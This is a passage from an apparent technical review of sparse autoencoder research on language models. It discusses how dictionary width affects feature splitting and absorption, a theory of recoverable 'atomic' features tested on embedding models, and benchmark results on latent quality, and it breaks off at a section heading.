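One latent fully captures a feature that is a single direction, so further latents for that feature add nothing. If every feature is like this, the best SAE with $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, and doubling the width doubles the number of features found.

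Extra latents may keep reducing the loss on a curved feature, with each covering a shorter stretch of the curve. Suppose the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly, so adding latents to the same feature keeps helping a little. If $\alpha$ is large, rare features are much rarer than common ones, so finding them reduces the total loss very little. If all features are curved in this way and $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

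A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. The team simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature was curved and all the others were single directions. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all on the curved one. A $\beta$ of 0.05 gives about this result, because after 97 million latents, one more on the curve still reduces the loss by about as much as the first latent for the 3-millionth feature.

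Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model's true features. Their estimates of $\beta$ come from SAEs trained on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. But when the feature's strength also varied, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

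The evidence on $\alpha$ is harder to interpret. The team ranked Gemma Scope latents by how often they fired and found that frequency fell as rank to the power $-0.57$ in one SAE and $-0.74$ in another. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their own formula, however, the power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. Zipf's law, which roughly fits the concepts in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Whether $\alpha$ is negative or about 0.5 to 0.7, rare features would be common enough for extra latents to keep capturing them. But latents may not fire as often as the model's features occur, because absorption and splitting both change latents' firing rates.

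If thousands of latents covered one curve, many would have nearly identical decoder directions. The team found few such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. In one with 262,000 latents, whenever a latent had a nearly identical neighbour, that neighbour was dead. This also suggests that large numbers of latents are not concentrated on a few curves at that width. Curvature could still have milder effects, such as the higher error floors that Zaher and colleagues found at more curved layers.

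### Why the best dictionary splits and absorbs

Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that the loss itself favours splitting and absorption, so better training may not prevent them. Dorrell studies optimal solutions to the L1 problem, with no limits on the encoder, and derives conditions that all of them must meet.

One condition concerns pairs of latents. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, and let $\bar z_2$ be the second latent's value minus its average. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of

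$$\frac{\bar z_2}{\lvert \min \bar z_2 \rvert}$$

over the inputs on which the first latent is off. Suppose the first latent represents dogs and the second labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the fraction is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that both latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" if the first fires on every dog.

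Splitting meets the condition by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, so that only one fires at a time. Absorption meets it by changing "dog" to "dog, but not a labrador". Dorrell treats the two as versions of the same solution. Another condition implies a form of hedging, in which the dog latent must take on part of the labrador direction if the dictionary has no labrador latent.

An optimal dictionary with unlimited width would keep splitting latents until each direction in the data had its own. If two latents fire on an activation, a single latent pointing straight at it could reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. The exceptions are activations so close to the decoder's offset that the penalty outweighs the benefit of representing them. This resembles the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues described. The atomic-feature theorems, covered in the next part, are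 more favourable to wide dictionaries.

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE was run on other layers, on French and German text, or on code. Real SAEs therefore seem to obey this condition on data like their training data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so an SAE that meets it may still not be optimal. Still, the theory weakens the common inference that a model lacks a general representation of dogs if its SAE has no "dog" latent.

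### Whether the number of features levels off

Under the same theory, an extra latent can lower the loss only if the error on some activation exceeds a threshold set by the L1 coefficient. Stronger sparsity pressure should therefore make a dictionary stop growing sooner.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) found this pattern in a small network with 64 neurons. The network learned three tasks, and in each it had to determine whether an odd or even number of four bits were on. Tasks this simple limit how many meaningful features there can be. The researchers trained SAEs with about 32 to 1,024 latents and counted "effective features". This count is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation, so ten equally active latents count as ten, while a latent that hardly ever fires adds almost nothing.

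With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary widened. At 0.01, it kept growing at every width tested, which the team attributes to splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

A similar plateau in a language model would be harder to interpret, because the measure gives little weight to rare latents. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues counted only 5,600 effective features, although 21,000 latents fired. The count could level off while a wider dictionary was still finding rare features, which an auditor might want most.

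### Accurate reconstruction without the true features

Theories about the best dictionary are less useful if training never reaches it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and made some appear only alongside others. In the main experiment, Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 features, and no latent merged two features in the way theory predicts for a simple two-feature case. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser, gave the same result.

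Most latents pointed between the true directions. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. With other settings fixed, doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%. In 5 of 20 runs, it also gave a feature two matching latents. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

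However, these SAEs were hardly sparse. Only about 4 to 8 features were present in a typical activation, but at least 75 latents fired, more than the 64 dimensions of the space. With that many active latents, an SAE can easily reconstruct activations accurately without finding the true directions. SAEs for language models usually have far fewer active latents than dimensions, so this failure may not apply to them.

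*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each SAE the right width and L0. Its synthetic data has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, so the task was possible.

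Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but the synthetic test suggests that an SAE could do this while finding almost no true features. Anthropic's SAEs may still have found some, since many of their latents have clear meanings and predictable effects on the model. The synthetic test also used random directions, with 32 per dimension.

### How far these results apply to language models

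Synthetic results are most convincing when researchers have found the same mechanism in a real model, as they have for absorption. The experiment on "short" traced the missing information to one latent and removed it. The evidence for hedging is also fairly direct, since old latents changed when researchers added new ones. The claim that most SAEs have too low an L0 relies on an indirect measure and on how well a few latents classify text.

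*SynthSAEBench* argues that most earlier synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic, and introduces a larger dataset with correlated, hierarchical and overlapping features. SAEs trained on it show several problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models, including weak performance as classifiers and poor latents despite good reconstruction. The dataset can therefore help identify possible causes of these problems, although the same problem can have a different cause in a real model.

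The numbers carry over poorly to language models. The figure of 3 million features from 100 million latents depends on values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen for a simulation. Toy models also assume a definite list of features, usually with perpendicular directions, but a language model may have no such list.

Toy experiments also treat a dictionary as either too narrow or too wide, but a real one can miss some features while splitting others, as the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary did. How many extra latents would go to missing features rather than further splitting depends on how common the missing features are and how much splitting reduces the loss. Nobody has measured either well enough to predict the result.

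## A theory in which wider dictionaries recover lasting features

In October 2026 Peng and colleagues argued that splitting eventually reverses, which would make it matter less. In their theory, a language model has a fixed set of basic features, and a wider dictionary keeps the common ones that a narrower dictionary found and adds rarer ones. This is the strongest recent case for scaling SAEs, and researchers can test its predictions.

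### A fixed set of atoms

The theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which the model's activation on an input $x$ is $f(x) = A\,z(x)$. The columns of $A$ are the directions of the $M$ basic features, called atoms, and the entries of $z(x)$ are their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero at once.

The result depends mainly on two further conditions. First, the atoms' directions must be distinct enough that different combinations of $K$ atoms never produce nearly the same activation. Formally, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Second, any $K$ atoms must be able to occur together, with varying relative strengths.

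Under these conditions, the atoms are unique. Suppose that another dictionary with $M'$ entries meets the same distinctness condition and reconstructs every activation exactly, using at most $K'$ entries at a time. Then $K'$ must be at least $K$. If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the two dictionaries are the same except for the order of their entries. If $M'$ is smaller than $M$, then $K'$ must be at least $2K$.

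A vocabulary for street photographs shows why. Suppose each photograph contains two things in varying amounts, such as a sidewalk and a tree or a sidewalk and a dog, and each thing has its own word. If "sidewalk" is replaced with a word for a sidewalk plus an equal amount of tree, describing a photograph of a sidewalk and a dog takes three words instead of two, because the tree has to be subtracted. An SAE's latents can't take the negative value that this subtraction requires.

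If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, no single direction can reconstruct every blue square. Free variation in strength therefore also rules out the blue-square latent that Leask and colleagues used to argue against canonical units. Nobody has checked how freely feature strengths vary in a real language model.

The team used AI to prove the final versions of its theorems. It also published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so the open question is whether the theorems' assumptions hold.

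### What a narrow dictionary is guaranteed to find

Real SAEs are probably narrower than the full list of atoms, and none reconstructs activations exactly. The team's main result, which it calls the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, meaning the share of inputs on which it is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the prevalences of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

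$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on the number of latents or atoms. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary doesn't have to be the best possible, but its error must be within a constant factor of the best.

The proof begins with a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms. Its average error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so a near-optimal dictionary must also have a small error and cannot reconstruct a much more common atom badly. It is harder to show that the dictionary reconstructs that atom with one latent rather than many. The team proves that when the error is low, each common combination of atoms has a single group of latents that spans the same space. Comparing these groups then isolates individual atoms. For example, the groups for "sidewalk and tree" and "sidewalk and dog"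 share one latent, which must be the one for "sidewalk".

The number of atoms guaranteed depends on how quickly prevalence falls. If prevalence falls as rank to the power $-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, then $T(m)$ is proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the guarantee covers on the order of $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ atoms. With $\alpha = 2$, this is $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover about 362 atoms, up to a constant that could make the number much smaller. If $C$ were 100, for example, the guarantee would cover 36. Widening the dictionary 256-fold, to the 34 million latents of Anthropic's widest dictionary, would multiply the number by only 16.

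The theorem gives no useful guarantee under Zipf's law, where $\alpha = 1$. If a model had ten times as many atoms as the dictionary had latents, even the most common atom would be less than half as prevalent as the whole tail. The concepts that Templeton and colleagues counted in Claude 3 Sonnet roughly followed Zipf's law, and firing rates in two Gemma Scope SAEs fell even more slowly with rank. The theorem may therefore provide no useful guarantee for the models where people most want wide dictionaries.

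Peng and colleagues call these guarantees fairly weak and suspect that stronger ones are possible. They trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations built from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms present at a time, and recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. With $\alpha = 1.6$ and the correct number of active latents, about 95% of the latents at each width had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, several kinds of SAE found almost none of the true features, but that test had four times as many features per dimension and more than twice as many present at once, which made the distinctness condition harder to meet.

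### Three tests on embedding models

The team tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare texts. For each model, the team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors, with widths from 512 to 131,072. It raised the number of latents that could fire on each vector from 32 at the narrowest widths to 128 at the two widest.

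The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary will have a counterpart in every wider one. The team counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one match per comparison. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five wider dictionaries. When the team compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

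Two controls for the Gemini SAEs help interpret these numbers. In one, the team retrained the narrower dictionary with 128 active latents. In the other, it kept width and sparsity the same and changed only the random seed.

| Width | Match in every wider dictionary | Same test, 128 latents active in the narrower one | Match in one retrained dictionary of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
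| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

At 32,768 latents, widening the dictionary loses only slightly more directions than retraining it at the same width, so most of the turnover seems to come from the random seed rather than splitting. At 512 latents, retraining preserves almost all directions, but a third of those that survive retraining disappear somewhere among the eight wider dictionaries. This is consistent with the theory, because a very narrow dictionary has to mix atoms together.

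Even where the share of persistent directions falls, their number also grows with width, from 303 at a width of 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. Directions at 32,768 qualify more easily because there are only two wider dictionaries left to match.

If latents only divided activation space into smaller regions, they should behave like the clusters found by k-means, a method that assigns each vector to its nearest centre. When the team increased the number of clusters, all of them became smaller. Wider SAEs instead kept a similar number of broad latents and added a longer tail of rare ones. This is some of the best evidence against the worry that extra latents only partition the space more finely. However, the width and sparsity settings partly determine the shape of the tail.

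As the recovery principle predicts, common latents were also more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen one that did not persist 80% to 92% of the time.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full data and on four subsets, including the datasets built from Wikipedia and the datasets built from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched, depending on the pair of training sets. At most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, matched, and typically 1% did. They are an easy baseline to beat, because components with similar variance can rotate among themselves when the data changes. Some pairs of training sets also overlapped,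 which makes matches more likely.

For the third prediction, the team tested whether a wide dictionary has latents for both general categories and their subdivisions. It used three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,000 cities, and six taxonomic ranks of living things. For each category, it picked the one latent that best identified the members in half of the data and scored it on the other half. Average scores at every level of each hierarchy were highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

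No dictionary reliably detected a city's continent from its name alone, so the team had the model embed the question "what continent is [city] in".

The team also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for pairs in which one latent covers a broader category than the other. It found 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". A pair qualified if the general latent fired on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the specific one, so many pairs could still contain the gaps that absorption leaves.

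An earlier version of the theory, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that SAEs trained on different embedding models would share features. In the October experiments, about 11,000 latents in the widest Gemini dictionary matched a latent in the widest Nemotron dictionary, with firing patterns correlated at 0.7 or more. That is only 8% of either dictionary. At a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to about 27,000, and these looser matches include latents for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities.

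### How a lost general latent can return

The theory has to explain why researchers keep finding splitting and absorption. Peng and colleagues propose that both are "mesoscale" effects, which appear at intermediate widths and disappear when the dictionary is wide enough. Their clearest example is the latent for words that begin with "a". The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which that latent fires.

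| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of the words in place of the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent reappears alongside the specific ones.

The team explains this with a "molecular" model, in which a latent in a narrow dictionary can be a molecule, or fixed combination of atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is a cat or a dog. A dictionary with only one latent for these atoms does best with a mixture of all three, which fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves.

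If "pet" and "cat" always have strength 1, however, the two combined latents already reconstruct both animals exactly, so the third latent adds nothing. It helps only when the strengths vary. If "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has 0.5, the "pet plus cat" latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.125, while separate latents leave none. The general latent's return therefore depends on the strengths varying freely, as the uniqueness theorem does.

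A version of the recovery principle for hierarchies makes this dependence explicit. It covers families with one parent and two children, and guarantees separate latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as each of the three, provided the family is common enough. It does not fix their directions, because

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p),$$

where $p$ is the parent, $c$ is the child and $\lambda$ is any number that keeps the latents' values from becoming negative. Absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$, in which the parent's latent has the value $z_p - z_c$. In the example of "short" from Chanin and colleagues, both strengths were 1, so the value was zero and the general latent stayed off. The theorem assumes that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. The absorbed latent would then need a negative value, so absorption would no longer give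 an exact reconstruction.

The number of active latents also matters. Representing a cat with separate "pet" and "cat" latents activates two latents, while a combined "pet plus cat" latent activates only one. Dorrell's theory, in which the best dictionary always splits or absorbs, uses an L1 penalty that penalizes the second latent. TopK adds no penalty for a second latent as long as the total stays within the limit of k active latents.

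This suggests a simpler explanation for the table. The team raised the number of active latents along with the width, so the general latent might have returned because more latents could fire. When it retrained the narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared, and the team concluded that splitting "may primarily be the result of over-constrained sparsity". The example is therefore weak evidence that widening a dictionary helps by itself, and better evidence that too low an L0 damages general latents at any width.

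The same problem affects another of the team's results. Related latents often have similar directions, as with the Claude 3 Sonnet latents for places around San Francisco. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* treats such similarity as evidence that latents are not atomic. Peng and colleagues agree that those latents are not atomic, regarding them as molecules that share an atom, but expect a larger budget to separate them. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", median similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, but the number of active latents also doubled, from 64 to 128.

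The team does have an example of a narrow latent that looks like a mixture. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, and the widest dictionary had a separate latent for each. This resembles the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs. But the team broke the narrow latent into parts by assuming that the latents of its widest dictionary were atoms. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, breaking a wide dictionary's Einstein latent into parts that resembled a narrow dictionary's latents. Since both decompositions work fairly well, neither shows which latents are basic.

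### How strict a match at 0.7 is

The matching threshold is too loose to rule out splitting. In the pet example, the mixture that the narrowest dictionary learns has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "pet plus cat" and 0.82 with "pet", so it would count as persistent at every width, even though no latent in the middle dictionary fires on all pets.

Comparing firing patterns helps less than one might expect, because a latent could lose half of its inputs to a more specific one and still pass. If half of all pets are cats and pets are rare, a latent that fires equally strongly on every pet has a correlation of about 0.71 with one that fires only on cats. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude this case, but it would not exclude the match between directions. The hierarchy test is more informative here because it directly measures how well one latent covers a whole category.

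Comparing firing patterns is still worthwhile. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that dictionaries can look fairly stable from one run to the next while the latents that fire on a given input do not. In the Gemini SAEs with 4,096 latents, the two measures of stability differed by 13 percentage points.

### Whether the results carry over to generating models

Peng and colleagues studied the output of an embedding model, which is an easier target than the residual stream of a model that writes text. The embedding model produces one vector per text, for comparing meanings. A residual stream has a vector for every token, and later layers use it to work out grammar, spelling and the next word. They name residual streams as a natural next test. They did not edit activations to see how a model's behaviour changed, so their results show that latents persist and match categories,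 but not that a model uses them.

No direct reply to the October paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but several recent studies bear on it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests which latents in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M reappear under other random seeds. Its results are less favourable to the idea that prevalence decides which latents last. A stable latent fired more often than an unstable one only 61% of the time, and in GPT-2 small, frequency predicted stability no better than chance. The comparison with the October paper is imperfect, because this study varied seeds instead of widths and left out latents that had fired fewer than 100 times. Latents with many similar neighbours were the most stable, which would count against the molecular model if such clusters consist of temporary mixtures.

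The same study shows that raising the number of active latents has limits. On Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable across three seeds when 64 could fire, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. The last setting is half the number of dimensions in the activation, and it left most of the dictionary rarely or never active. Following the theory means allowing more active latents, but the theory doesn't give the value of $K$ needed to know when to stop.

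Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, developed a separate theory of atoms and tested it on models that generate text and images. They measured whether a dictionary's directions are distinct enough for each activation to have only one sparse description. With $K$ active latents, any two directions must overlap by less than $1/(2K-1)$, or about 0.01 for $K = 50$, under a measure of overlap adapted to the data. They scored each dictionary by the highest quantile of overlap and activity at which this condition still holds. TopK SAEs, the kind used in the embedding experiments, scored between 39% and 54% on Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5 models. SAEs whose latents fire above a positive threshold or below a negative one scored over 98%.

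The atomic theory could still hold for these models despite a low score, since the overlap condition is sufficient for a unique description but not necessary. A low score suggests that the choice of encoder could matter as much as width. On one dataset, Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored about 70% at 16,000 latents and 69% at 65,000.

Features with more than one dimension are a more basic challenge. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that such features cause splitting in any SAE that gives each latent a single direction. Peng and colleagues respond to this general objection with the example of the days of the year. The embeddings of the 366 dates have a curved structure, and they recovered a similar shape from the activations of only twelve month-related latents. Both theories can explain this result, because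 the twelve latents could be atoms or pieces of a curve, but they make different predictions about wider dictionaries. As the dictionary widens, the month latents should last if they are atoms, but narrower latents should keep replacing them if they are pieces of a curve.

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, rejects a premise that both sides share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition and that they can study a network's own neurons directly.

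The atomic theory can be reconciled with seed instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found as a sign of "basis ambiguity rather than noise", meaning that different runs use different directions to represent the same region. The uniqueness theorem does not cover such regions. If three atoms lie in one plane, some weighted sum of their directions is zero, which violates the distinctness condition whenever $K$ is at least 2. A model could therefore have many atoms that every good dictionary recovers, along with crowded regions that have no single correct description at any width.

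## Whether wider dictionaries do better on tasks

A latent can persist across widths and match a recognisable category without being useful. Several teams have therefore scored SAEs of different widths on tasks other than reconstruction, such as detecting a known concept or erasing information about a person from a model. Wider dictionaries tend to do better on tests that score latents one at a time, and worse on tests of whether a few latents cover a whole concept.

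### OpenAI's measures of latent quality

In 2024, Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether their SAEs for GPT-2 small contained features that they expected a good dictionary to have. They collected 61 datasets of text with yes-or-no labels, such as positive or negative sentiment. For each dataset, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big].$$

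Here $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is latent $i$'s score before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A low value means some latent closely tracks the labelled property. Wider dictionaries generally had lower values, but part of that gain comes simply from having more latents to choose from, because the best of 100,000 candidates will usually do better than the best of 1,000 even if the extra ones are arbitrary. The team called the measure "quite noisy" and noted that it relies on people guessing which features are natural.

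The OpenAI team also measured how well simple token patterns could explain each latent. Earlier automated methods mostly gave high scores to descriptions that covered all the cases where a unit fired, even if they covered many others too. For example, the description "stop" scored highly for a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". This problem gets worse as dictionaries widen and latents become more specific. The team therefore used Neuron to Graph, a program that trims each example to the shortest ending that still makes the latent fire and replaces tokens that don't matter with wildcards. They then tested the patterns on other text. One latent's pattern was right 97% of the time when it predicted firing, but it caught only 56% of the cases where the latent fired.

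Dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once were the easiest to explain this way. The team also replaced the latents' values with values predicted from the patterns and fed the result back into GPT-2. This harmed GPT-2's predictions less when the dictionary was wider and sparser. But the program can express only very simple patterns, so it would miss the meaning of a more abstract latent.

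Another measure, ablation sparsity, captured how narrowly each latent affects the model's output. The team set one latent to zero at one token and recorded the change in every possible next token's score at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. If $v$ is the list of changes, $(\lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2)^2$ is the effective number of scores affected. For example, it equals 10 if ten scores change equally and the rest stay the same. By this count, ablating a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Latents in wider dictionaries generally had narrower effects.

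Splitting alone could improve the last two measures. A latent for digits in base64 strings is easier to describe with token patterns than one for all base64 text, and it probably affects fewer next tokens. The results are good evidence that latents in wider dictionaries are more specific, but weaker evidence that they represent features a narrower dictionary lacked.

### SAEBench and the cost of more specific latents

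In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. They trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They focused on the Gemma results because Pythia, the smaller model, may represent many of the tested concepts poorly. The table gives six of the measures.

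| Measure | What a good score means | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | Better |
| Automated interpretability | A latent's description predicts when it fires | Better |
| Sparse probing | A single latent detects a known concept | Little difference |
| Absorption | General latents still fire on specific cases | Worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka |
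| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing a few latents affects only the intended class | Worse for most designs |

To score automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from examples and then predicts which of 14 new passages will make it fire. Ten of the passages are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. Random passages also rarely show that a description is too broad. If a latent fires only on "don't stop", the description "stop" will usually score well, because few random passages contain the word. A higher score for a wider dictionary therefore doesn't show that the descriptions capture how specific its latents are.

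The absorption score extends the first-letter test by Chanin and colleagues to partial absorption. It measures the share of first-letter information that comes from latents other than those meant to represent the letter. If the "starts with S" latent supplied a quarter of the first-letter information for "short" and other latents supplied the rest, the score for that word would be 0.75.

To measure spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues deliberately train a biased classifier to tell professors from nurses. They use only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most relevant to gender, usually 20, to zero and test the classifier on a balanced group. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained only on profession reaches 95%, the score is $(80-60)/(95-60)$, or 0.57.

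Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants and dentists. The team removes the latents most relevant to one class, measures the drop in accuracy on that class, and subtracts the average drop on the other classes. Both tests require a small group of latents to contain all of a concept and little else, which is harder if widening the dictionary has spread the concept over more latents.

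The scores may also be lower because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by removing between 5 and 500 latents from SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most designs still did worse at the greater width. Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved, although ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores overall. Splitting and absorption are therefore plausible causes of the decline, but the experiment did not trace it to either.

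Short training could also have hurt the wider dictionaries, because every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens. However, the team found a similar pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, which Google DeepMind had trained on billions of tokens. The wider SAEs recovered more of the loss and scored better on automated interpretability, but did worse on absorption and both removal tests. Undertraining may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

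Matryoshka SAEs are the main exception. The smallest of their nested subsets has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so it needs general latents that work without the specific ones. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best designs at typical L0, but beat them on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, and above an L0 of 200 they were often no better than other designs. So the harm from widening depends partly on the training method.

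### Why clearer latents can still miss their subject

Wider dictionaries scored as more interpretable on *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), as they did on SAEBench. *CE-Bench* uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about the same subject. Its score is the largest difference in any latent's average value between the two stories, plus the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the stories, minus a penalty for having many active latents. Among 15 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the score rose as width increased from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000.

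This is limited support for wide dictionaries. CE-Bench takes the largest value over all latents, which gives a wider dictionary more chances to score well, as with OpenAI's probe loss. Gulko and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty to make their score agree as closely as possible with SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which they used as the ground truth. The two benchmarks therefore give less independent evidence than they appear to. CE-Bench also can't detect a concept scattered over many latents, because it uses only the most responsive one.

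In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent fires on text similar to its usual examples. They gave a language model 15 passages on which the latent had fired, but no description of the latent, and asked it to write ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires.

In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs from the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka. In one SAE with a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on at most half of the new passages. Reading the examples for one of these latents would not reveal that it misses so many similar cases.

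Poor imitations by the language model do not seem to explain the result. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or needed a longer passage to fire, which removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The decline remained when they controlled for how often latents fired, but the sensitivity of the rarest latents, which are the main reason to build a very wide dictionary, is unknown.

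These results help explain how interpretability and absorption can both rise as dictionaries widen. Automated interpretability tests a latent's description mostly on passages that activate the latent and on random ones, and hardly ever on passages that fit the description but don't activate it. A wider dictionary can therefore have latents that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors.

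### Forgetting invented authors

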